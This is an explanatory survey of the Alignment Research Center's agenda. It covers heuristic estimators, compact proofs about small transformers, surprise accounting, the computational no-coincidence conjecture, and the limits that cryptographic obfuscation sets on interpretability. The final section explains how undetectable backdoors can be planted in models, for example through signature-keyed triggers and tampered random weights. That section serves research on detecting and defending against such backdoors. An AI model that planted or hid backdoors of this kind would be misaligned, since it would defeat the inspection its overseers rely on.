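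Neither property helped much in finding an estimator. A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator's own output, without improving anything else. Both properties also involve estimates of what the estimator will return, so they constrain it little until somebody has written its code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that avoids self-reference. They chose a probability distribution over similar quantities Y and measured the errors directly. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0, with the average taken over that distribution, so adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce its average squared error. Given estimates from several arguments, linear regression finds a weighted sum of them that is accurate with respect to each one.

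ARC's researchers ran into trouble with one of the simplest problems they could find, estimating the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four variables have 3 such pairings, while twenty have about 655 million. An argument can organise a large part of this sum so that it is quick to compute.

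Merging two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. The paper proves that counting these is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the inputs on which a Boolean circuit outputs 1. The proof turns a logical formula into two sets of pairings that overlap once for every solution of the formula. The theorem covers only weighted sums, but the paper conjectures that no efficient method of any kind can merge the estimates accurately. It also gives a method for merging them approximately by sampling pairings, but this can take exponentially long if the two arguments are nearly the same.

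A second test involved the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one takes every choice of one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the results. Different presumptions of independence lead to three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Regression merges them accurately when the entries are random. But for a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros, the merged estimate is negative, even though a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids this problem. That formula has a natural justification but is not accurate in the required sense.

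There was also no principled way to choose the distribution. The researchers wanted an estimate to follow from the arguments alone, without assuming a population of similar problems. They concluded that accuracy could not replace the two original properties, and they had no version of the principle that satisfied them. The step on which Christiano had expected significant progress within six months was still unsolved almost two years later.

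They also had not settled how to handle cherry-picked arguments. If someone calculates all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, each calculation is correct but the total is misleading. They did not know whether the estimator should detect this or whether they needed a separate measure of an argument's quality.

By October 2024 ARC was more interested in another approach, in which an explanation is a statistical model of the values inside a network. For example, researchers might fit a normal distribution to the values in each layer and use it to answer questions about the network's behaviour. They could then search for an explanation by training the statistical model to be consistent from one layer to the next and to account for the behaviour being explained. A normal distribution is much too simple to explain everything a network does, and ARC had not yet found a rich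 enough class of models or a suitable loss function for training them.

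## How does a heuristic explanation differ from a formal proof about a network?

New arguments can overturn a heuristic explanation of a network, but not a correct proof. ARC accepts this loss of certainty because it does not expect anyone to find useful proofs about large networks. It bases this view partly on a study it funded, in which researchers wrote proofs about very small networks.

### Formal verification

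Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. For a neural network, the claim might be about every input ("the network never gives a dangerous output") or an average ("the network answers at least 95% of questions correctly"). Someone first has to define "dangerous" or "correct" exactly.

The simplest way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input and record the results. If the network reads k symbols, each with v possible values, there are vᵏ inputs. An input of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possibilities, and an input of twenty has about 10³⁶.

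A proof can also start from the weights. If each unit outputs its total when that total is positive and zero otherwise, an exact analysis may have to consider two cases per unit, or up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Verification programs can avoid listing these cases by calculating a range that is certain to contain each unit's value, then using those ranges to find the next layer's. But the ranges also allow combinations of values that never occur together, so they tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

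Most such work proves only local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input leave the answer unchanged. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's behaviour on all its inputs together. They expected that understanding how the network worked would make the proof much shorter.

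### Finding the largest number

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wanted to prove that each network's accuracy was at least some number b.

Their proofs have two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for every network of this design, a certain program never outputs a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on the weights of one network. The second part is much longer, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

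Next they worked out how the networks found the largest number. A transformer has a component called attention, which gives each item in its input a weight and passes on information from the items in proportion to these weights. In these networks each number got about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest usually got most of the weight. The network then copied the number it was attending to.

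This let the researchers skip most of the inputs. They proved that if a network is right on certain simpler lists, it must also be right on the original list. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The number of steps needed to check them grows with v³ instead of vᵏ. An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends mostly on the size of a number. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes that the network gets the worst of them.

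| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how a detail of the network's structure can improve a bound. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking all three variables together would take too long. Minimising f and g separately is quick, but the two minima may use different values of y, which makes the bound too low. If g depends mostly on y, the proof can get a better bound by averaging g over z and adding this average to f before minimising. The remainder of g is then small, so minimising it at a different y lowers the bound only slightly.

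Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. They also tried them on 604 more networks that took lists of five, ten or twenty numbers. With twenty numbers, running a network on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

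To measure understanding, they counted how many free parameters each proof left unexplained. This number was about 2³⁰ when they ran the network on every input and between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the shorter proofs. Across strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter but give looser bounds, because a simplified description leaves out details of the network. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

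The study covers only a toy task and single-layer networks. The researchers could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and they acknowledged that the proofs had taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

### Noise

Their main obstacle was what they called compounding structureless noise. The table of attention weights is the product of several matrices and consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers could replace each of the original matrices with its own simple pattern, leaving a small error in each. But they did not know how these errors were related, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way.

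Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) show how loose a bound can be when it is computed one matrix at a time. In one product of matrices, the largest difference between two entries in the same row is about 1.8, but this method gives an upper bound of about 97.

In the real network, the errors mostly do not reinforce one another. This may be simply because they are unrelated, in which case there may be no short proof of it. Gross and colleagues suspected this was common in neural networks. They suggested that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, citing ARC's paper on the presumption of independence.

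### Later proofs

The first networks had only attention, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a network with an ordinary layer of 512 units. The network added two numbers modulo 59, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per unit. This let them bound the layer's error on all inputs in time proportional to the number of weights. Their bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05.

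In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on their own explanation ran in 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but 0% for about half. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not work the way the explanation described. A proof based on an explanation from earlier research guaranteed 0% for every network.

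The failed proofs therefore revealed real gaps in understanding. But Wu and colleagues warned that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the people who turned it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. A tight bound is strong evidence in its favour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of how networks work, because explanations score better when they are accurate and simple.

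In all these studies, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the values in many layers of the original network as combinations of a few "features" from a shared list. If the description of one layer has an error of at most ε, the error in the next is at most Kε plus a new error, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. When K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

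Other researchers have applied existing verification programs to interpretability. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches image-recognition networks for small parts that provably give the same results as the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers use as stand-ins when interpreting language models. They bounded how far a stand-in could differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms.

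Ladner and Althoff had to do this one layer at a time, because the verification programs do not yet scale to a full language model. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the stand-ins became less faithful in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors in those layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in reduced its proved maximum error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive the change of words.

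### Assuming there is no hidden structure

ARC concluded from the compact proofs that guarantees for large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, argued that the notion of proof is too strict. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving that no hidden structure exists, which mathematicians often find extremely hard. Nobody has proved, for example, that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though almost everyone expects it.

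A heuristic explanation relies on the presumption of independence instead, so it treats the digits of π as random and estimates 1/10. People who study networks already reason like this informally. If they find that a curve detector feeds into another curve detector in a later layer, they normally conclude that the first helps activate the second, without proving that no other unit cancels its effect.

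Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on a real network in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, where he estimated the accuracy of a network that found the largest of ten numbers. For each possible largest number, he worked out from the weights how much attention it and the other numbers would get. From this he estimated the network's score for each possible answer, and then the probability it would assign to the correct answer.

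Wu described each uncertain quantity by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its second-lowest tenth and so on. To add two quantities, he assumed that they were independent, calculated all 100 possible sums, sorted them and grouped them back into ten. The calculation, which took about three seconds, therefore did not have to account for how the errors might reinforce one another.

Wu estimated an accuracy of 99.992%, and the measured value was 99.990%. For similar networks, the proof based on three different numbers had guaranteed 91.4%, although Wu used a slightly different measure of accuracy. His result is less impressive than it looks, because a guess of 100% would also have been very close. For a harder test, he made 100 less accurate networks by adding random noise to the weights. His estimates followed these networks' accuracy but were about 2.5 percentage points too high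 on average.

A proved lower bound can't exceed the true value, but a heuristic explanation offers no guarantee against overestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, but a search can miss something, especially if a network contains a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### Surprise accounting

The quality of a proof depends on its length and on how tight its bound is. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposed a single measure called surprise accounting:

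total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour once the explanation is given.

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. The first term counts how often something in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. Without it, people could explain anything by listing everything that happened.

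Hilton illustrated the method with an eight-input Boolean circuit. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations.

**No explanation.** If each output was equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits.

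The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. The remaining surprise is now 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two always carry opposite values and their correlation is −1. In later layers, either both wires in a pair have a NOT gate or neither does, which leaves their correlation unchanged.

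The AND and OR gates weaken this correlation if their types are independent. If TRUE is +1 and FALSE is −1, a gate with inputs a and b outputs (a + b + s(ab − 1))/2, where s is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. When we multiply this by the output of the corresponding gate in the other half and take the average, the terms containing s cancel because the gate types are random. This leaves half the correlation between the inputs, so over three layers of gates the correlation goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125.

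The final gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE. With a correlation of −0.125, this has a probability of (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 0.219, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125 and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. But the pattern adds 1 bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires it covers, on top of the 1 bit for the final gate. The total is 107.17 bits, hardly better than before.

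**The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. With this pattern included, the correlation no longer weakens, and the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, which leaves no surprise.

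| Explanation | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOT gates, AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof and the others are not, but surprise accounting can still compare them. It also provides a natural point at which to stop looking for a better explanation. Hilton made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and building the bottom half to be its opposite. That fixed the same 23 bits as the explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, the corresponding figure is the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. If a network has simply memorised some facts, a list of those facts may be the best explanation.

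The totals depend on which other circuits are considered possible. Counting 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If a third type of gate had been possible, noticing the OR would have added more than 1 bit. For a trained network there is no agreed set of alternatives, so two people could reach different totals for the same explanation.

In the example, one could also check every input beforehand. With a large network, developers might know only that it had behaved well on, say, 99% of a sample. They could look for the least surprising explanation of this fact, measured by total surprise, and then ask what it implies about the remaining inputs. For Hilton's circuit, the best explanation would probably still be the 23-bit one, which implies that the output is always TRUE.

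Hilton also proposed training a statistical model of a network's internal values to serve as its explanation, with total surprise as the quantity to minimise. Developers would train this model alongside the network, so that it could also explain how the weights came about. If this worked, the compute required might grow in proportion to the compute used to train the network, instead of exponentially as with a list of cases.

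Wu had not calculated the total surprise of his own explanation, but he strongly suspected it was too high. ARC later calculated the total for an explanation of a much smaller network, with ten parameters, that picks out the smaller of two numbers. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, the explanation accounts for almost exactly the network's actual error rate, about 1 in 13,000. Its total surprise is 40 bits, made up of 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹. ARC thought this was plausibly as much as training had put in, and considered the network fully understood.

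That analysis covered the regions of inputs one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, the same approach would need more bits than the weights contain. ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but for most purposes it now asks whether an estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

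## Does every surprising computation have an explanation?

Surprise accounting can show which of two explanations is better, but it cannot guarantee that a good one exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that whenever a network behaves in a very surprising way, there is a reason that someone could write down. This belief comes from a general view about mathematics, which ARC's researchers turned into a precise conjecture in 2023. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presented the conjecture to complexity theorists in 2025.

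### Gowers's principle

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are so sure of some things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody has ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

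Gowers defends the belief by first arguing that if the digits were biased, there would have to be a reason. He calls this the no-coincidence principle: if something happens in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits, but 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of bias.

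He also gives a case where the reason is known. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, with twelve nines after the decimal point. By chance, a number would come this close to a whole number about once in a trillion times. Number theorists can explain it by writing the number as a series that begins with the whole number 640,320³ + 744 and whose remaining terms are all tiny.

An explanation of why something is true doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but when ARC discussed the example in 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

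No one has proved the principle. Doron Zeilberger, another mathematician, described it in *Opinion 90* as an unprovable belief that most of his colleagues take for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that, given what complexity theorists know about the difficulty of proofs, it is surprising that mathematicians have any good reasons to rely on.

Gowers applies the principle only to "natural" statements, roughly those that mathematicians can state without arbitrary constants. ARC wanted to replace this judgement of taste with a count. As Hilton explained, if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about ten of them will happen, and none needs a reason. ARC's version applies to events so unlikely that we would not expect even one among all the possibilities.

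### The conjecture

ARC chose reversible circuits as its setting. A reversible gate never gives the same output for two different inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. A circuit made of such gates computes a permutation, meaning it rearranges the possible strings without mapping two of them to the same string.

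ARC considers circuits C that turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. A circuit has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π (unrelated to the number), such that:

- if C has the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts;
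- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers. Each layer has n gates, each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires, and no wire enters two gates in the same layer. Each gate is chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC doubts that these details matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix the bits well.

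### Why the property is so unlikely

Suppose a circuit behaved like a completely random permutation. Of the 2³ⁿ strings, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each of these has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of landing on a string that also ends in n zeros. On average, 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ of them do. The property P requires that none do. If we treat the inputs as independent, this has a probability of

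(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

since 1 − 2⁻ⁿ raised to the power 2ⁿ is about 1/e, and the exponent here is 2ⁿ times as large.

With n = 1, there are eight strings of three bits, and the four that end in 0 must all land on the four that end in 1. They could land on any of 70 equally likely sets of four strings, and only one of these sets works, so the exact probability is 1/70. The formula is much too high here because it does not account for two strings being unable to land in the same place. For large n, this makes the true probability lower than the formula gives by a factor of only about 2.7.

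| n | Strings | Strings ending in n zeros | Exact probability of P | e^(−2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 1 in 217 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 512 | 64 | about 1 in 9,500 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 | about 10⁹ | about 10⁶ | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |

With n = 20, ARC's random circuits have 400 layers of 20 gates, and fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits fit this description. A random permutation has property P with probability about 10^(−455,000), so if all these circuits behaved like random permutations, we would not expect even one of them to have the property.

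Yet some circuits do have this property. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. Here the reason is obvious. ARC claims that there is always a reason, and that it can be given in a short advice string.

The estimate depends on random reversible circuits behaving like random permutations. Cryptographers have conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) proved the weaker result that, in a deep enough random circuit with a regular layout, the outputs for any k inputs are almost as random as those of a random permutation. This improved on a result Gowers published in 1996.

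Even k = 2 is enough to make P rare. If pairs of inputs behave almost independently, the number of inputs that map to a string ending in n zeros has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this number is zero is at most about 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is far larger than e^(−2ⁿ), but it is below 1% once n reaches 7. Hilton wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P were not rare.

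### Earlier versions

ARC first tried out the idea by counting triangles in a random graph. The graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. There are n³ possible triangles, and each has all three sides with a probability of about 1/n^1.5, so the average is about n^1.5 triangles. The standard deviation is about n^0.75. ARC considered it an outrageous coincidence if the number of triangles was of order n^(1.75+ε) or more, for any fixed ε > 0. That is more than n standard deviations above the average, which is so unlikely that none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should have that many triangles by chance.

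In this setting the no-coincidence principle is true. The checker has to run in time proportional to the number of lines, since with more time it could count the triangles. For each pair of groups, a matrix records which points are joined, and the number of triangles is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of the three matrices. The checker first counts the lines at each point and accepts if these numbers are abnormal. If they are normal, there can be unusually many triangles only if one of the matrices, after we subtract its average entry from every entry, stretches some list of n numbers far more than a random matrix would. The advice string is that list, and the checker can confirm the stretching by going through the lines once.

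Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents. The principle held for permanents even though they are #P-hard to compute, but the reason was uninteresting. ARC decided that these settings were not rich enough and turned to circuits, which can express a great deal of mathematics. For example, Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is equivalent to a statement about a family of circuits.

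The first version for circuits concerned ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons:

- **Random circuits do not behave like random functions.** An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information, and over many layers the differences between inputs tend to disappear. Most very deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so there is nothing surprising about one that always outputs 1.
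- **The checker could ignore the advice.** It could run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if it got seven 1s. A random function would pass with a probability of only 1/128, which is less than 1%.

ARC next considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. A random function would output all zeros on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs, so a checker would have to try about 2ⁿ inputs to find one, which takes too long. This version removed the shortcut, but ordinary random circuits still lost information. The current version uses reversible gates because they cannot lose information.

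If someone found another shortcut that made this version of the conjecture true without requiring any explanations, ARC would want to revise it too. ARC thinks an unsatisfying proof of this kind is more likely than an unsatisfying refutation.

### The relation to NP and coNP

A single counterexample shows that a circuit lacks P, so deciding whether a circuit has P is a problem in coNP. ARC showed that it is also coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

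The argument starts with an ordinary circuit C that has n input bits and one output bit. C is satisfiable if it outputs 1 on at least one input, and deciding that a circuit is *not* satisfiable is a standard coNP-hard problem. ARC defines a new function on 3n bits, divided into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each:

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1,

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if C(x) = 0,

where z̄ is z with every bit flipped. Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible.

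If an input ends in n zeros, every bit of z is 0. If C(x) = 1 for such an input, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C′ has property P exactly when C is unsatisfiable, meaning that C(x) = 0 for every x. For example, if C is a single AND gate, then C(11) = 1, so C′ leaves the string 110000 unchanged and does not have P.

A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly states the reverse, that P is true when C is satisfiable. That would make the problem NP-hard instead. The corrected version supports ARC's conclusion in the main text.

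We also need to build a suitable circuit from small reversible gates. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* cites the basic result that reversible gates can simulate an ordinary circuit using a circuit of proportional size. The simulation needs spare bits that start at 0, and the block z can supply them because P concerns only inputs where z is all zeros. If z is too short, we can lengthen it by giving C some extra inputs that it ignores. The circuit computes C(x) in part of z, copies the answer to the last bit of z, undoes the computation and flips the last bit. The output then ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. When z is not all zeros, this circuit may differ from C′, but those inputs do not affect P.

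If a checker satisfied the conjecture and never accepted a circuit that lacked P, its advice strings would be short certificates for a coNP-hard problem. NP would then equal coNP, which ARC and most theorists do not believe. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows the checker to be wrong about some circuits. The checker could, for example, accept any circuit with unusual proportions of the different gates, because few random circuits have them.

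Sometimes the checker has to accept circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Among the strings of 2n bits, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being mapped to a string that also ends in n zeros. The expected number that are is 1, so the probability that none are, and that the circuit therefore has P, is about 1/e, or 37%. Since the checker must accept every circuit that has P, the observation that the first n bits are unchanged ought to be enough for it to accept. It will then also accept the 63% of these circuits that lack P.

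### Could anyone settle the conjecture?

Refuting the conjecture would be a major result in complexity theory. If NP equalled coNP, there would be a perfect checker and the conjecture would be true. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* therefore points out that a refutation would prove that NP differs from coNP. This would also prove that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, not ARC's property. The post's author is nevertheless inclined to think that the conjecture is false.

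To refute the conjecture, a critic would have to show that every possible checker misses some circuit with the property, without giving a short proof that that circuit has it. Describing an infinite family of circuits and proving that they all have the property would not be enough. A checker can accept formal proofs as advice, so the critic's own proof would serve as the advice for every circuit in the family.

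ARC does not expect anyone to prove the conjecture either. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which means the axioms neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has the property purely by chance. Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely, but ARC expects that it is impossible to rule out.

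The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a simpler example of such a statement in an answer on the website Edge. Reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. The digits of large powers of two seem to follow no pattern, so a match is very unlikely, but a proof would need a pattern.

ARC still thinks that someone could find a particular checker that very probably works, even if nobody could ever prove it. There is little direct evidence so far. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits that had the property and found that the structure responsible was immediately obvious. Larger circuits have far more room for structure that is hard to see.

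### What an answer would show about trained networks

ARC is interested in circuits because of an analogy with neural networks. A trained network has a much lower loss than a network with random weights, which is very surprising if one knows nothing about how it works. If every surprising fact of this kind has an explanation, some structure in the weights should account for the low loss. ARC wants to explain all of the network's performance in this way, including facts it has learned about its training data, but the explanation doesn't have to be one that people can understand.

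In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) restated the conjecture for random neural networks. They wrote that a working checker would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. That would make interpretability more promising. ARC also expects such a checker to be a step towards formalizing heuristic arguments.

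Even if the conjecture is true, it falls well short of what ARC needs for trained networks. It is only a claim that suitable advice exists, and finding that advice could take far more computation than training the network did. The checker also gives only a yes or no answer about a single property, whereas ARC wants to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic action. ARC acknowledges, too, that the conjecture doesn't require the advice to describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

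If the conjecture is false, Dunbar and Aaronson would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But the conjecture would be false even if the circuits that defeated each checker were extremely rare and looked nothing like what gradient descent produces. Someone might have deliberately scrambled them, for instance. To draw a conclusion about ordinary networks, researchers would also need to know how often training produces inscrutable ones.

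In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a network with such an unlikely property may, by default, have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He likes the question because it has a definite answer, and either answer would reveal something new about the prospects for interpretability.

When ARC published the conjecture, its researchers had not worked on it directly for some time, but their belief in the overall agenda still depended partly on it. ARC wrote that if someone refuted the conjecture, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense and change its research direction.

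## Does cryptography put some network behaviour beyond explanation?

Even if ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is true, somebody still has to find the explanations. Cryptographers can rewrite a program so that, under widely held assumptions, no efficient algorithm can work out from the code how the program works. If a network's structure were equally hard to recover from its weights, no efficient algorithm could find the explanations from them alone.

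### Scrambled programs

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can make sense of its code. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues described an ideal version called a "virtual black box". Anything people can compute from the obfuscated code, they could also compute by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

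Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) turns a circuit into a scrambled circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Once the two are padded to the same size and scrambled, no such algorithm can tell which method the code uses. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient iO method in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

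*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the agenda that ARC published in 2026, accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated a model's weights in this way. It describes iO as hiding everything but a program's input-output behaviour, but that is the definition of virtual black-box obfuscation. iO guarantees only that the scrambled code reveals no more than any other program of about the same size that computes the same function. This is still a problem for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which depends on knowing why a model gave an output. If two mechanisms would produce the same outputs, the scrambled code does not show which one is at work.

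But iO does not refute the claim that an explanation exists. Scrambling a circuit uses random bits, and an advice string can contain the original circuit along with those bits. A checker can repeat the scrambling, confirm that it gets the same code, and then study the original. Finding that string is hard for someone who has only the scrambled code.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Hiding something in a model does not always require iO. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could return a model that passes all the bank's tests but approves any application after a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. Only someone with the company's secret key would know what to change.

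They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the company's model from an honestly trained one. They proved that such backdoors exist in three settings, each under its own assumption:

| What the inspector can see | Type of model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's outputs | Any | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Weights, training data and random numbers used | Random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
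| Weights, training data and random numbers used | One hidden layer of random units | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the first setting, finding one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would amount to forging a signature. People who have seen some of the altered applications still cannot make new ones. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent.

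Random Fourier features is a simple learning method that trains only the output layer and leaves the first layer's weights at their random starting values. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a grid of points with many dimensions. In the last setting, it would require finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network of connections.

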